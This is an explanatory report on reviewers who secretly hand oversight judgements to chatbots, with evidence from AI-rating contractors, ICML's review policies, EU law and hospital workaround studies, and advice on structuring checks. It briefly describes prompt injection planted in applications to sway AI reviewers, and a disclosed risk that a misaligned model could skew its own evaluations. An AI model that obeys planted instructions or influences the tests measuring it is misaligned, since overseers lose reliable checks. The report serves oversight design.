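# Undisclosed Delegation of Human Oversight to AI and How to Detect It

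## What undisclosed delegation of oversight is

Undisclosed delegation of oversight happens when a person responsible for checking something has an AI make the judgement, while those who rely on the check still believe that a human made it. Organisations appoint people to check AI systems and other work in which a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, a doctor confirms or rejects a diagnostic program's finding, a peer reviewer judges a scientific paper, and a data rater scores a chatbot's answers. The law sometimes requires such checks. The EU's AI Act, for instance, makes effective human oversight a primary safeguard, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

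On 22 September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported a clear instance, in which firms supplying workers to OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for having AI do work that the firms had hired humans to do (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published eight days earlier, describes the job. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI uses the results to improve the chatbot, including by making it less sycophantic.

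Other contractors check the raters. The rules in one internal document ban these checkers from using AI to review work or write feedback, including Grammarly and AI translation. The rules also ban text detectors, including GPTZero, as unreliable. These are programs that estimate from the wording whether an AI wrote a text. Checkers instead look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and tasks finished very fast. They must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and they must not tell a rater why they suspect AI, since raters who know the signs can hide them.

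Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits people to train AI models. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that when the company confirms contractors have done so, "we immediately remove them from the project". One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. "I just needed a little boost and turned to AI to help me," the contractor said, adding that they had felt no joy in the work.

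This evidence shows that the practice exists, but not how common it is. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but that was only an impression. Another said that when colleagues post an example in Slack and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. But the colleagues who answer probably look for the same signs as the person who asked, so their agreement is a poor guide to how often they are right. Tangermann reports in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* that a spokeswoman for Mercor, the employer, had already told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to rate AI outputs, even though Mercor makes them install time-tracking software. The problem also occurs outside contract work. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML caught hundreds of its peer reviewers breaking a ban on AI.

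### The definition

Undisclosed delegation of oversight occurs when three conditions hold at once. First, a rule, contract or law assigns a check to a person. This assignment is an oversight duty, and the person who holds it is a reviewer. Second, an AI makes the judgement that the duty assigns to the reviewer. Third, someone who relies on the check does not know that an AI made the judgement.

The dismissed raters appear to meet all three conditions. Mercor says it hires people for their expertise and judgement, but an AI supplied the judgement and the raters presented the result as their own.

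Most arguments about whether oversight was delegated will be about who made the judgement. A rater who decides which reply is better, writes down why, and then has an AI tidy the grammar has used it only for polishing. Doing this under OpenAI's contractors' rules would break them, but the rater would still have done the checking. A rater who asks a chatbot which reply is better and rewrites its verdict in their own words has delegated the duty, even though a human wrote the text. Even a perfect text detector would get both cases wrong, because it would flag the first rater and clear the second.

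The condition about who knows is also hard to apply when only some people know. A team leader may know that raters use a chatbot but not tell the client who is paying for human ratings. The delegation is still undisclosed to the client, which matters because the check exists for the client to rely on.

### Where the boundaries lie

Rubber-stamping means approving without real examination, and a reviewer can do it without using a second AI. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, or formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example of ceremonial review. A hiring manager sees candidates' scores as red, amber or green, concentrates on the green ones, and only glances at the red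 ones before rejecting them. Fatigue can lead reviewers who began conscientiously to do the same. Mitchell and colleagues describe users of AI agents who approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Cox spoke to a contractor who sometimes chose ratings at random or deliberately picked the worst reply. A search for AI-written text would not detect such ratings, even though they are worse than having none.

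In automation bias, a reviewer looks at the case but trusts the system under check too much and defers to it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. The study itself supplied the suggestions, so the radiologists had nothing to hide. The EDPS argues that if someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The results of automation bias are therefore similar to those of undisclosed delegation, but it involves no second AI and no concealment.

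Authorised assistance is AI use that the rules allow and that those who rely on the check know about. It can be extensive. A hospital might openly have one program read scans and another check the readings, with a doctor stepping in only when the two programs' results differ. The same use of AI can therefore be authorised assistance in one workplace and undisclosed delegation in another, so nobody can conclude much from a reviewer's software history without reading the rules.

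In other cases, the organisation itself misleads people. The ICO found that most of the employers it engaged with regarded their recruitment tools as decision support, while the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated decisions. EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), say that an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Organisations have a motive to try, because some protections in EU data law apply only where a decision rests solely on automated processing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that adding a nominal human can therefore take a system outside those protections. Their title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to talk of a "human in the loop" that puts a system in the best possible light. In such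 cases the organisation knows, or ought to know, how its decisions are made, whereas it is usually among the deceived when a reviewer delegates oversight without disclosing it.

Undisclosed delegation partly overlaps with what *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls "fictional human oversight", in which a process looks human-supervised but the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. The term fits a case where an employer allows ninety seconds for a review that needs an hour, but it fits less well when a reviewer has the hour, the file and the power to overrule the machine, and still sends the case to a chatbot. These situations are hard to tell apart from the log alone, because both are recorded as human approvals.

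### What the organisation loses

In a hypothetical oversight unit, 40 reviewers each check 50 AI decisions a day, 2,000 in all. If six of them (15%) secretly pass their cases to a chatbot, 300 of the chatbot's verdicts are recorded under a human's name each day.

The most obvious loss is a second, independent judgement. A check is worth having to the extent that the checker's mistakes fall in different places from the mistakes of the system under check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models judging the same claims, and their starting point is an identity that holds for any two sources of yes-or-no errors. If one errs at rate $p_1$ and the other at rate $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then the rate at which both err on the same item is

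$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The product $p_1p_2$ is what coincidence alone would give. The rest is the extra overlap that comes from shared blind spots.

That overlap is large among the best language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies pick the better of two answers, over 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the usual formula for correlated votes, the three gave about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Two earlier papers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found more overlap among more capable models, so better models may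 not solve the problem.

Suppose each decision in the invented unit is a yes or no, and that the system under check and whoever checks it each get 10% wrong. The 300 delegated decisions then contain 30 errors. A checker whose errors are independent of the system's would let 3 of them through, while a chatbot whose errors correlate with the system's at 0.56 would let through 18.

A fair objection to this comparison is that human reviewers are not independent of the machine either. Automation bias makes their errors more like the system's, and a bored human may well get more than 10% wrong. A well-chosen AI checker could do better than a tired person, but choosing well is hard. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of tests, but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim (9.8% of false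 claims within families, 8.9% across them). Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones (models that anyone can download), but the small ones were right only about two-thirds of the time. An organisation that wants an AI checker can weigh these findings and test candidates before picking one. It can't do this when six reviewers pick in secret, because it doesn't know which model did the checking or how often that model is wrong.

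The unit also loses a person who can answer for the decision. If somebody appeals, the reviewer named on the file can only repeat the chatbot's reasons or make up new ones, because the reviewer never weighed the case. To decide whether a decision is solely automated, the ICO asks whether a human can exercise real influence over it before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, or simply applies the system's output without meaningful consideration. It classes the hiring manager's "red" rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button. That example doesn't involve a chatbot, but the same reasoning seems to apply to the 300 delegated decisions. The unit could then owe people the safeguards that go with automated decisions without knowing it.

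Finally, the record of human review becomes false, and it can make the system look better than it is. On the same assumed error rates, a reviewer whose errors were independent of the system's would agree with it on 82% of decisions, while the chatbot would agree on 92% because it repeats so many of the system's mistakes. A manager reading the log would see six reviewers agreeing unusually often with the system, and might take that as evidence that the system is good. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a high rate of unchanged approvals can reflect either a strong model or ceremonial review. Delegation is a third explanation, and the log alone can't distinguish it from the other two. In the OpenAI case, the false record can also affect the model itself, since the ratings are used to improve ChatGPT as if they were human opinion.

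### True and false positives

Any method for finding the six will miss some of them and accuse some of the other 34. Suppose a test gives this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates to a chatbot | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Does the check personally | 3 | 31 | 34 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The true positive rate is the share of delegators the test flags, here 5 of 6, or 83%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent reviewers it flags, here 3 of 34, or about 9%. The chance that a flagged reviewer is innocent is 3 in 8, or about 38%, though people often mistake the false positive rate for this chance. Unlike the false positive rate, it depends on how many reviewers delegated. If nobody in the unit had delegated, a test with the same false positive rate would still flag three or four people, all of them innocent.

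It also matters whether the false-positive rate is measured per review or per reviewer. The 34 honest reviewers produce 1,700 reviews a day, or 50 each, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of honestly written reviews would raise about 17 false alarms daily. If those alarms fell at random, each honest reviewer would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one false flag in a single day ($1-0.99^{50}$), and within a week or two nearly everyone in the unit would have been flagged.

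## Decide which parts of the check a person must do

If the only rule is "check the decision yourself", reviewers have to guess whether they may ask a chatbot what a technical term means or have it find the relevant regulation. An organisation can remove most of the guesswork by splitting the check into steps and stating how much AI use it allows at each one. Most checks have five steps. The reviewer gathers the material, understands it, judges it, writes down the judgement with reasons, and approves or rejects the result under their own name.

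Each step then gets one of three marks. "Human only" means the reviewer finishes the step without AI. "AI if disclosed" means the reviewer may use an approved tool but must record its use. "Free" means the reviewer may use AI without reporting it, as with a spelling checker. If an AI mistake in a step could change the verdict without the reviewer noticing, the step needs to be "human only", or at least "AI if disclosed" so that others know where to look for the mistake.

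By that test, a person must clearly do the judging and an AI may check the spelling, but understanding is harder to classify. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) point out that an AI's account of a case can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because it can leave out or overemphasise evidence. A reviewer who reads only that account can't see what is missing from it.

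### ICML's two policies

For its 2026 conference, ICML wrote two policies and assigned one of them to each reviewer. Policy A bans language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B lets reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish a review, but not to judge. Its lists of allowed and forbidden uses fit the five steps fairly well:

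| Step | Allowed under Policy B | Forbidden under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Finding related work and its links to the paper | Giving the paper to a tool that trains on logged data or keeps it without limit |
| Understanding | Asking about the paper and its background concepts | Asking for a summary of the paper |
| Judging | Nothing | Asking about quality, significance, strengths or weaknesses; asking for key points or for questions to put to the authors |
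| Writing | Polishing the finished review | Asking for an outline or a full review |
| Approving | Nothing | Passing on responsibility: the reviewer answers for the entire content |

ICML's Policy B lets reviewers ask an LLM what a theorem means but not ask it to summarise the paper. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025) explains that summarising would work against the organisers' aim of keeping human assessment central. A reviewer who asks about a theorem is probably already reading the paper, whereas a summary can replace the reading, and Policy B requires reviewers to read the whole main text. The ban on asking for suggested questions also makes sense, because a good question for the authors usually points at a weakness. However, a reviewer can still delegate a judgement through what looks like a clarifying question, such as whether a proof is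 correct, and ICML's examples don't cover that case.

ICML also suggests that reviewers read the paper with a language model at hand, then work without the model to write a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, an overall judgement with three main reasons, and questions for the authors. They return to the model only afterwards, to polish the text. This order guards against anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. People who check AI decisions are more exposed to this than peer reviewers, because the AI's decision is what they have to check. An organisation could hide that decision until the checker has recorded their own, at least for a sample of cases.

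ICML asked authors whether their paper required Policy A or allowed Policy B, and asked reviewers which policy they preferred. It then assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Papers that required A went only to reviewers working under A, while papers that allowed B could go to reviewers under either policy. Every reviewer who preferred A got it. Some who preferred B could also be assigned A, though ICML designed the matching to minimize this. Reviewers with a paper of their own that required A had to be willing to follow A, and reviewers who broke their assigned policy could lose their own submissions.

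Agarwal and colleagues settled on two policies because past reviewers disagreed. They sent one survey to 500 of them and got 74 replies. As reviewers, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred policy A and about 30% strongly preferred policy B, while as authors they split roughly in half. With so few replies, sampling error alone could put the 40% off by 11 points either way. Polishing was by far the most popular use of language models, with about 70% saying they were likely to use one for it. About 40% said that losing such help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore allowed polishing under policy B, although this ruled out some ways of detecting violations.

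Policy B authorises AI assistance, but ICML shows a reviewer's policy only to that reviewer. Authors who allowed B know that a language model may have helped with some of their reviews, but not which ones, and the senior reviewers who weigh those reviews don't know either. That may be enough disclosure for a conference that keeps AI away from the verdict. In the invented unit, someone might appeal against a single decision, so the record should show the AI use in each case.

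### What the law requires

A conference can set its own rules for peer review. When an AI system makes or informs decisions about people, EU law also limits which parts of the check an organisation can delegate to AI.

The AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support.

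Neither article mentions a reviewer who consults a second AI. Article 14 refers to interpretation tools, so using AI to help understand an output seems compatible with it. Asking a chatbot for the verdict is much harder to reconcile with either article, because the competent person with authority then only passes on an answer. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, and an AI can't be one of the two. The Act allows exceptions to this two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

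These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A system already on the market when the rules start will come under them only if its design later changes significantly, but existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

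Even then, the Act may do little to stop undisclosed delegation. Deployers will have to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs cover the system being checked and wouldn't show a chatbot open in another window. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of the bias will be hard to enforce. Deployers control much of the context, such as the caseload.

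Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It has exceptions for contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent, all with safeguards. Adding a person takes a decision outside the article only if their involvement is meaningful, and the test for this in EU guidelines is much like the ICO's. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far a person is involved and at what stage, and a list of marked steps would provide much of that record.

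In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. But nobody had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, and Uber could not show that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated and overturned the lower court on this point, reports Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers' side. It also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

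Uber lost this point because it lacked evidence. It could say who had done the reviews and where, but the court found no examples of the team talking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the deactivation permanent. So a "human only" mark is likely to protect an organisation only if the person's work leaves evidence, such as questions asked, documents opened or decisions changed.

### The case for open AI checking

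Many checks fall outside Article 22, and its exceptions allow some automation, so an organisation might reasonably ask why it should keep a person to do the judging. People tire, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automated systems erodes the skills needed to oversee them. An AI can check the last of 2,000 cases as carefully as the first, and far faster than a person. The organisation can test the AI before relying on it, and the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested chose the better of two answers more than nine times in ten. If the organisation discloses that an AI did the check, the record is also accurate.

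The error rates assumed earlier for the invented unit give this argument some support. Of the system's 200 errors a day, the chatbot would catch about 79, a person whose errors were independent of the system's would catch 180, and a rubber-stamper would catch none. On this measure, a reviewer who catches fewer than about 40% of them does worse than the chatbot, and a tired person at the end of a shift could easily fall below that.

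The other 121 errors come mostly from blind spots that the chatbot shares with the system, so running the same check again would catch few of them. A tired reviewer, by contrast, may do better after a break or with fewer cases.

AI reviewers are also easy to fool. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) cites experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Keuper that manipulated AI reviewers through prompt injection, the planting of instructions to the AI in the material it reads. An applicant could plant such instructions in a form or a CV. If they sway both the system and its checker, the two will make the same error, even if they looked independent in tests. The paper also cites evidence that language models rate their own text more highly. A chatbot used as the checker may therefore be too easily persuaded if the system it checks uses the same model to write its reasons.

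Testing an AI checker in advance helps, but it isn't enough to decide which parts of the check a person must do. Relins and Birks describe a 2025 study by Rein of AI-written code, chosen because a computer can test whether code works. Code that passed the tests was often still unfit for use. An AI checker could likewise score well on past cases with known answers and still fail in ways the answer key doesn't cover.

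### How AI assistance changes review scores

Peer review offers useful evidence on how people judge with AI help, because several reviewers score the same paper. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They counted a text as AI-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a language model had produced more than 15% of it.

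AI-assisted reviews at ICLR seemed to favour AI-assisted papers, but most of this difference disappeared when scores for the same paper were compared. In the raw averages, on a scale from 1 to 10, AI-assisted reviews scored papers written without AI 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. Adjusting for subject area barely changed this. Because these averages compared different papers, some much better than others, Sharma and colleagues also compared scores within each of the 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each type. The gaps were then 0.24 points for papers written without AI and 0.34 for AI-assisted papers. The difference between the two gaps, which measures favouritism, fell from 0.38 to about 0.10 and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.058).

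Most of the apparent favouritism was leniency towards weak papers. When another human reviewer had scored a paper 3 or lower, scores in AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in human ones, and the gap disappeared for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of this weakest group but only 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited from the leniency more often. This leniency is more worrying than favouritism would be for anyone designing a check, because the check is supposed to stop weak cases.

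These figures can't show that AI caused the leniency. Reviewers who turn to AI may be busier, less expert or more generous to begin with, and a measure based on vocabulary can't distinguish using AI to polish a review from delegating the review to it. ICML's scheme could provide better evidence, since its chairs may assign some reviewers to Policy A or B at random and compare the scores.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write entire reviews. It scored almost every paper between 6 and 7, regardless of quality. For ICLR 2025 submissions, its scores were higher than human reviewers' by 1.6 points for papers written without AI and 2.2 points for AI-assisted papers. Scores in real AI-assisted reviews were far less inflated, which suggests that many of the reviewers still exercised some judgement of their own. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be better at telling good papers from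 bad.

GPT-4o was too generous as a reviewer but too strict at the approval step. At ICLR, a senior reviewer called an area chair reads the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers, it accepted 19% of them, whereas the conference had accepted 47%. Yet when real area chairs appeared to have had AI help with writing, the papers they handled had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than others with similar scores. An organisation therefore needs to test an AI at the step where it plans to use it.

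### Marking the steps

This evidence favours using AI openly as an extra check, after a person has recorded a verdict. In the invented unit, the chatbot would disagree with the system on about 158 decisions a day, and the system would be wrong in about half of them. The unit could send any of those 158 that the first reviewer had approved to a second reviewer. At 50 cases per person, that would take about three reviewers' time at most. The chatbot couldn't anchor the first reviewer, who would already have recorded a verdict.

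Anthropic has disclosed a riskier use of AI. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic said it had used the model, under time pressure, to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence the tests meant to measure it. Disclosure doesn't make the model an independent checker, but it lets readers decide how far to trust the results and shows outside evaluators which parts they might want to repeat.

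For the invented unit, a reasonable set of marks would be:

| Step | Mark | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | AI if disclosed | The reviewer has the whole file and can open anything the AI left out |
| Understanding | AI if disclosed | The reviewer may ask about terms, rules and calculations, but not for a summary to use in place of the file or an opinion on the decision |
| Judging | Human only | The reviewer records a verdict before any AI check runs |
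| Writing | Free for spelling; AI if disclosed for polishing | The reviewer writes the reasons first |
| Approving | Human only | The reviewer has the authority to overrule the system |

Other oversight duties need different marks. The contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies are there to supply human reactions, and an AI that merely explains a reply to them could change what they report, so understanding should probably be human only for them as well. Polishing is also riskier for them than for the invented unit, because OpenAI uses their critiques to improve the chatbot, and an AI that tidies the wording may shift the emphasis.

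## Predict where delegation will happen, using research on workarounds

Marking a step "human only" doesn't keep AI out of it, because some reviewers will have both a reason to break the rule and an easy way to do it. An organisation that can predict where this is likely can change those conditions before it has to accuse anyone. The most relevant research, which dates back to at least the 1980s, is on workarounds, where people depart from a prescribed way of working to get past an obstacle or a conflicting demand. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where nurses sometimes skip a required medicine check that the record shows as done.

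### Why people work around a rule

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) presents a general theory based on more than 300 articles. It defines a workaround as a goal-driven change that people make to an existing system of work to overcome, bypass or reduce the effect of something they see as holding them back. The obstacle may be a broken scanner, an established practice or a manager's expectation. The goal may be the organisation's or purely personal. Mistakes don't count because they are unintended. The definition doesn't depend on ethics, so a workaround may be proper, questionable or fraudulent.

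The definition implies four preconditions: an established process or policy, people with goals that bear on it, an obstacle they could see as worth bypassing, and a way round it that they can think of and carry out. Many oversight duties have long met the first three, and chatbots have made the fourth easier to meet. Ten years ago, a reviewer who didn't want to do the work could approve every case unread, but couldn't easily produce fifty plausible sets of reasons. A chatbot can now write them in minutes, provided the reviewer can copy the cases into it.

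Alter traces workarounds to obstacles in the work and to mismatched goals or incentives, and the two often occur together. At an international hotel chain, the obstacle was a limit of 2 or 4 megabytes on email attachments. Staff who needed to send files to customers secretly used the faster guest network, even though they shared the chain's goals. Incentives seem to explain a case Alter takes from Derby and colleagues, who studied stroke diagnoses in two New England states in the 1980s. After insurers began paying hospitals by diagnosis, the share of strokes given the more severe, better-paid label rose from 28% to 72%. For a reviewer, a caseload that leaves no time to read is an obstacle, and pay per finished case is a mismatched incentive. Giving reviewers more time may do little to reduce delegation if their pay still depends on how many cases they finish.

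In Alter's account, a person perceives a need for a workaround, considers the possible ones, chooses one or none, carries it out and faces the consequences. Suppose a reviewer in the invented unit has 20 cases left to check in the last hour of the day. Three minutes a case isn't enough, so the reviewer could ask for more time, approve the rest unread or paste each case into a chatbot. Monitoring and conscience affect how the reviewer weighs the benefits, drawbacks and risks of each option. Asking for time might look like incompetence. Approving cases unread would leave empty or repetitive reasons that a manager could notice, whereas the chatbot's reasons would make it look as if the reviewer had done the work. So the reviewer chooses the chatbot and leaves on time.

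The manager sees 50 finished cases with reasons and concludes that 50 a day is a fair quota, so the workaround has hidden the problem that caused it. Several of the 58 studies reviewed in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) similarly warned that workarounds stop hospitals from learning what is going wrong.

Alter's theory is a good list of places to look, but it doesn't show how much each factor matters. Alter adjusted it until it fitted the published examples, and found no accounts of workarounds that people had considered but dropped. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, reviewed 84 papers and found none that had used the theory to study real cases.

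Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk also consider Alter's definition of a workaround too wide. In most of the cases they reviewed, something blocked the prescribed path, and people reached the same goal another way, leaving the block in place. They define workarounds this way, which excludes doctors who choose a diagnosis code because it pays better and an employee who disabled a work computer by infecting it with viruses from home.

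Undisclosed delegation fits the narrower definition when the check is meant to produce a correct decision and the reviewer honestly believes the chatbot will get it right, because the reviewer is then pursuing the same goal by another method. It doesn't fit if the check is meant to obtain a person's independent judgement, since a chatbot can't provide that. Alter's definition covers both cases, which makes it more useful for predicting what reviewers will do. But most of the research is about people trying to get a job done, and there is less evidence about people who simply want to avoid it.

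### What observers saw in Dutch hospitals

Hospitals that use barcodes to check medicines ask the nurse to scan the package and the patient's wristband before giving a dose. The computer compares both with the prescription and warns the nurse if they don't match. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) uses observations from four Dutch hospitals, which ended in 2016, to estimate how often nurses departed from this procedure and under what conditions.

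*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017) is the protocol for a study in which three pharmacy students followed nurses on their medication rounds. The students first had to pass an exam in observation. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what for, because the students' cover story was that they were monitoring how well the ward's medication distribution system performed. After each round, the students compared their notes with the ward's written procedures.

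The researchers recorded 5,793 medication administrations by 272 nurses to 1,230 patients and saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of them, or 62.7%. They had assumed a rate of 8% when calculating how many observations they needed. Not all of these workarounds were free choices. Procedural ones, such as scanning nothing at all, made up 36%, but another 28% involved patient identification, for example because the patient had no wristband to scan.

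The shares below are calculated from the counts van der Veen and colleagues published. The odds of a workaround are the number of administrations with one divided by the number without. The adjusted odds ratio compares the odds in two groups after allowing for the other factors in the study.

| Condition | Administrations with a workaround | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer patients per nurse | 44.6% | comparison group |
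| Six or more patients per nurse | 84.6% | 5.61 (2.90–10.83) |
| Morning round (6–10 a.m.) | 54.0% | comparison group |
| Evening round (6–10 p.m.) | 93.8% | 3.60 (2.11–6.14) |
| Less than two years' experience | 60.4% | comparison group |
| Two years' experience or more | 63.3% | 1.03 (0.60–1.76) |

Workload had by far the largest effect. The number of medicines per patient made no clear difference, so the effect seems to have come from the number of patients waiting. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest that nurses under pressure skipped the steps that took time.

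The interval understates the uncertainty in the size of the workload effect. Two of the hospitals averaged four and five patients per nurse, and the other two averaged six and seven. Comparing heavy and light workloads therefore partly meant comparing hospitals, each of which had its own barcode software. The statistical model allowed for differences between wards and between nurses but had no term for the hospital. If the busier hospitals also had clumsier scanners, some of the 5.61 is due to the scanners rather than workload. The day of the week is a weaker predictor. Workarounds were more likely on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays than on Sundays, which van der Veen and colleagues attribute to Sunday being quiet, but the other three weekdays didn't differ clearly from Sunday.

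The result for experience is inconclusive. An odds ratio of 1.03 means that the two groups behaved almost identically, but the interval allows for experienced nurses having 40% lower odds of a workaround, or 76% higher. The study also divided nurses only at the two-year mark, so it couldn't distinguish someone with three years on the wards from someone with thirty. Debono and colleagues' 2013 review includes a few studies that linked seniority or maturity to workarounds.

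*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) used the same observations and found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround (odds ratio 3.06, confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). In 78% of the errors, the patient never got the medicine. This is evidence against the idea that nurses skipped the check only when it was safe, though it doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors, since a nurse in a hurry may both skip the scan and forget a tablet.

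### Records that look complete

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, looked for the causes of workarounds at five US hospitals. They watched and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings and analysed the systems' logs. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses left out steps, did them in the wrong order or added their own. The causes included flat batteries, barcodes covered by labels reminding staff to scan them, computer carts too big for the patients' rooms, short staffing and a belief that scanning wasn't essential.

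Most causes led to several workarounds. The complaint that scanning was slower or harder than other methods was linked to 14 of the 15. Koppel and colleagues considered none of them malicious and doubted that repeating the rules or adding new ones would help. They argue that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, likewise found that interruptions and a poor fit with clinical work can easily undo the benefits of scanning.

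The most worrying finding for anyone who relies on records of human checks is that the records could look correct when nobody had checked the patient. Some nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, supply cupboards or their own belts, and scanned those. The computer then logged a correct scan of a patient whom nobody had identified. The logs showed that nurses had overridden the system for 10.3% of medicines, compared with the 62.7% that the Dutch observers saw. The hospitals and measures were different, so the size of the gap means little, but a log of overrides can't include scans of spare barcodes, because the system records them as correct.

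Some medicines are dangerous enough that a second nurse must confirm them. Koppel and colleagues found that some second nurses confirmed without looking. For *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) observed 91 shifts or parts of shifts at two Australian hospitals. They saw both nurses sign for a medicine while they were still preparing it, and then one of them took it to the patient alone. At one of the hospitals, the second nurse didn't have to enter anything; the first nurse typed the second nurse's name into a comment box. This is the hospital evidence closest to undisclosed delegation, because the procedure requires another person's judgement and the record shows one that may never have been made.

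### How organisations come to live with it

Older research on organisations describes three ways in which false records can become routine without anyone planning it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Engineers and managers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they treated a little more damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, and argues that the people involved didn't think they were breaking rules, because their idea of what was normal had shifted. A reviewer could drift in the same way, asking a chatbot about one difficult case, then every difficult case, then every case. Since nothing goes visibly wrong, each step makes the next seem harmless.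 Koppel and colleagues suspected they had missed some workarounds because hospitals had come to regard them as best practice.

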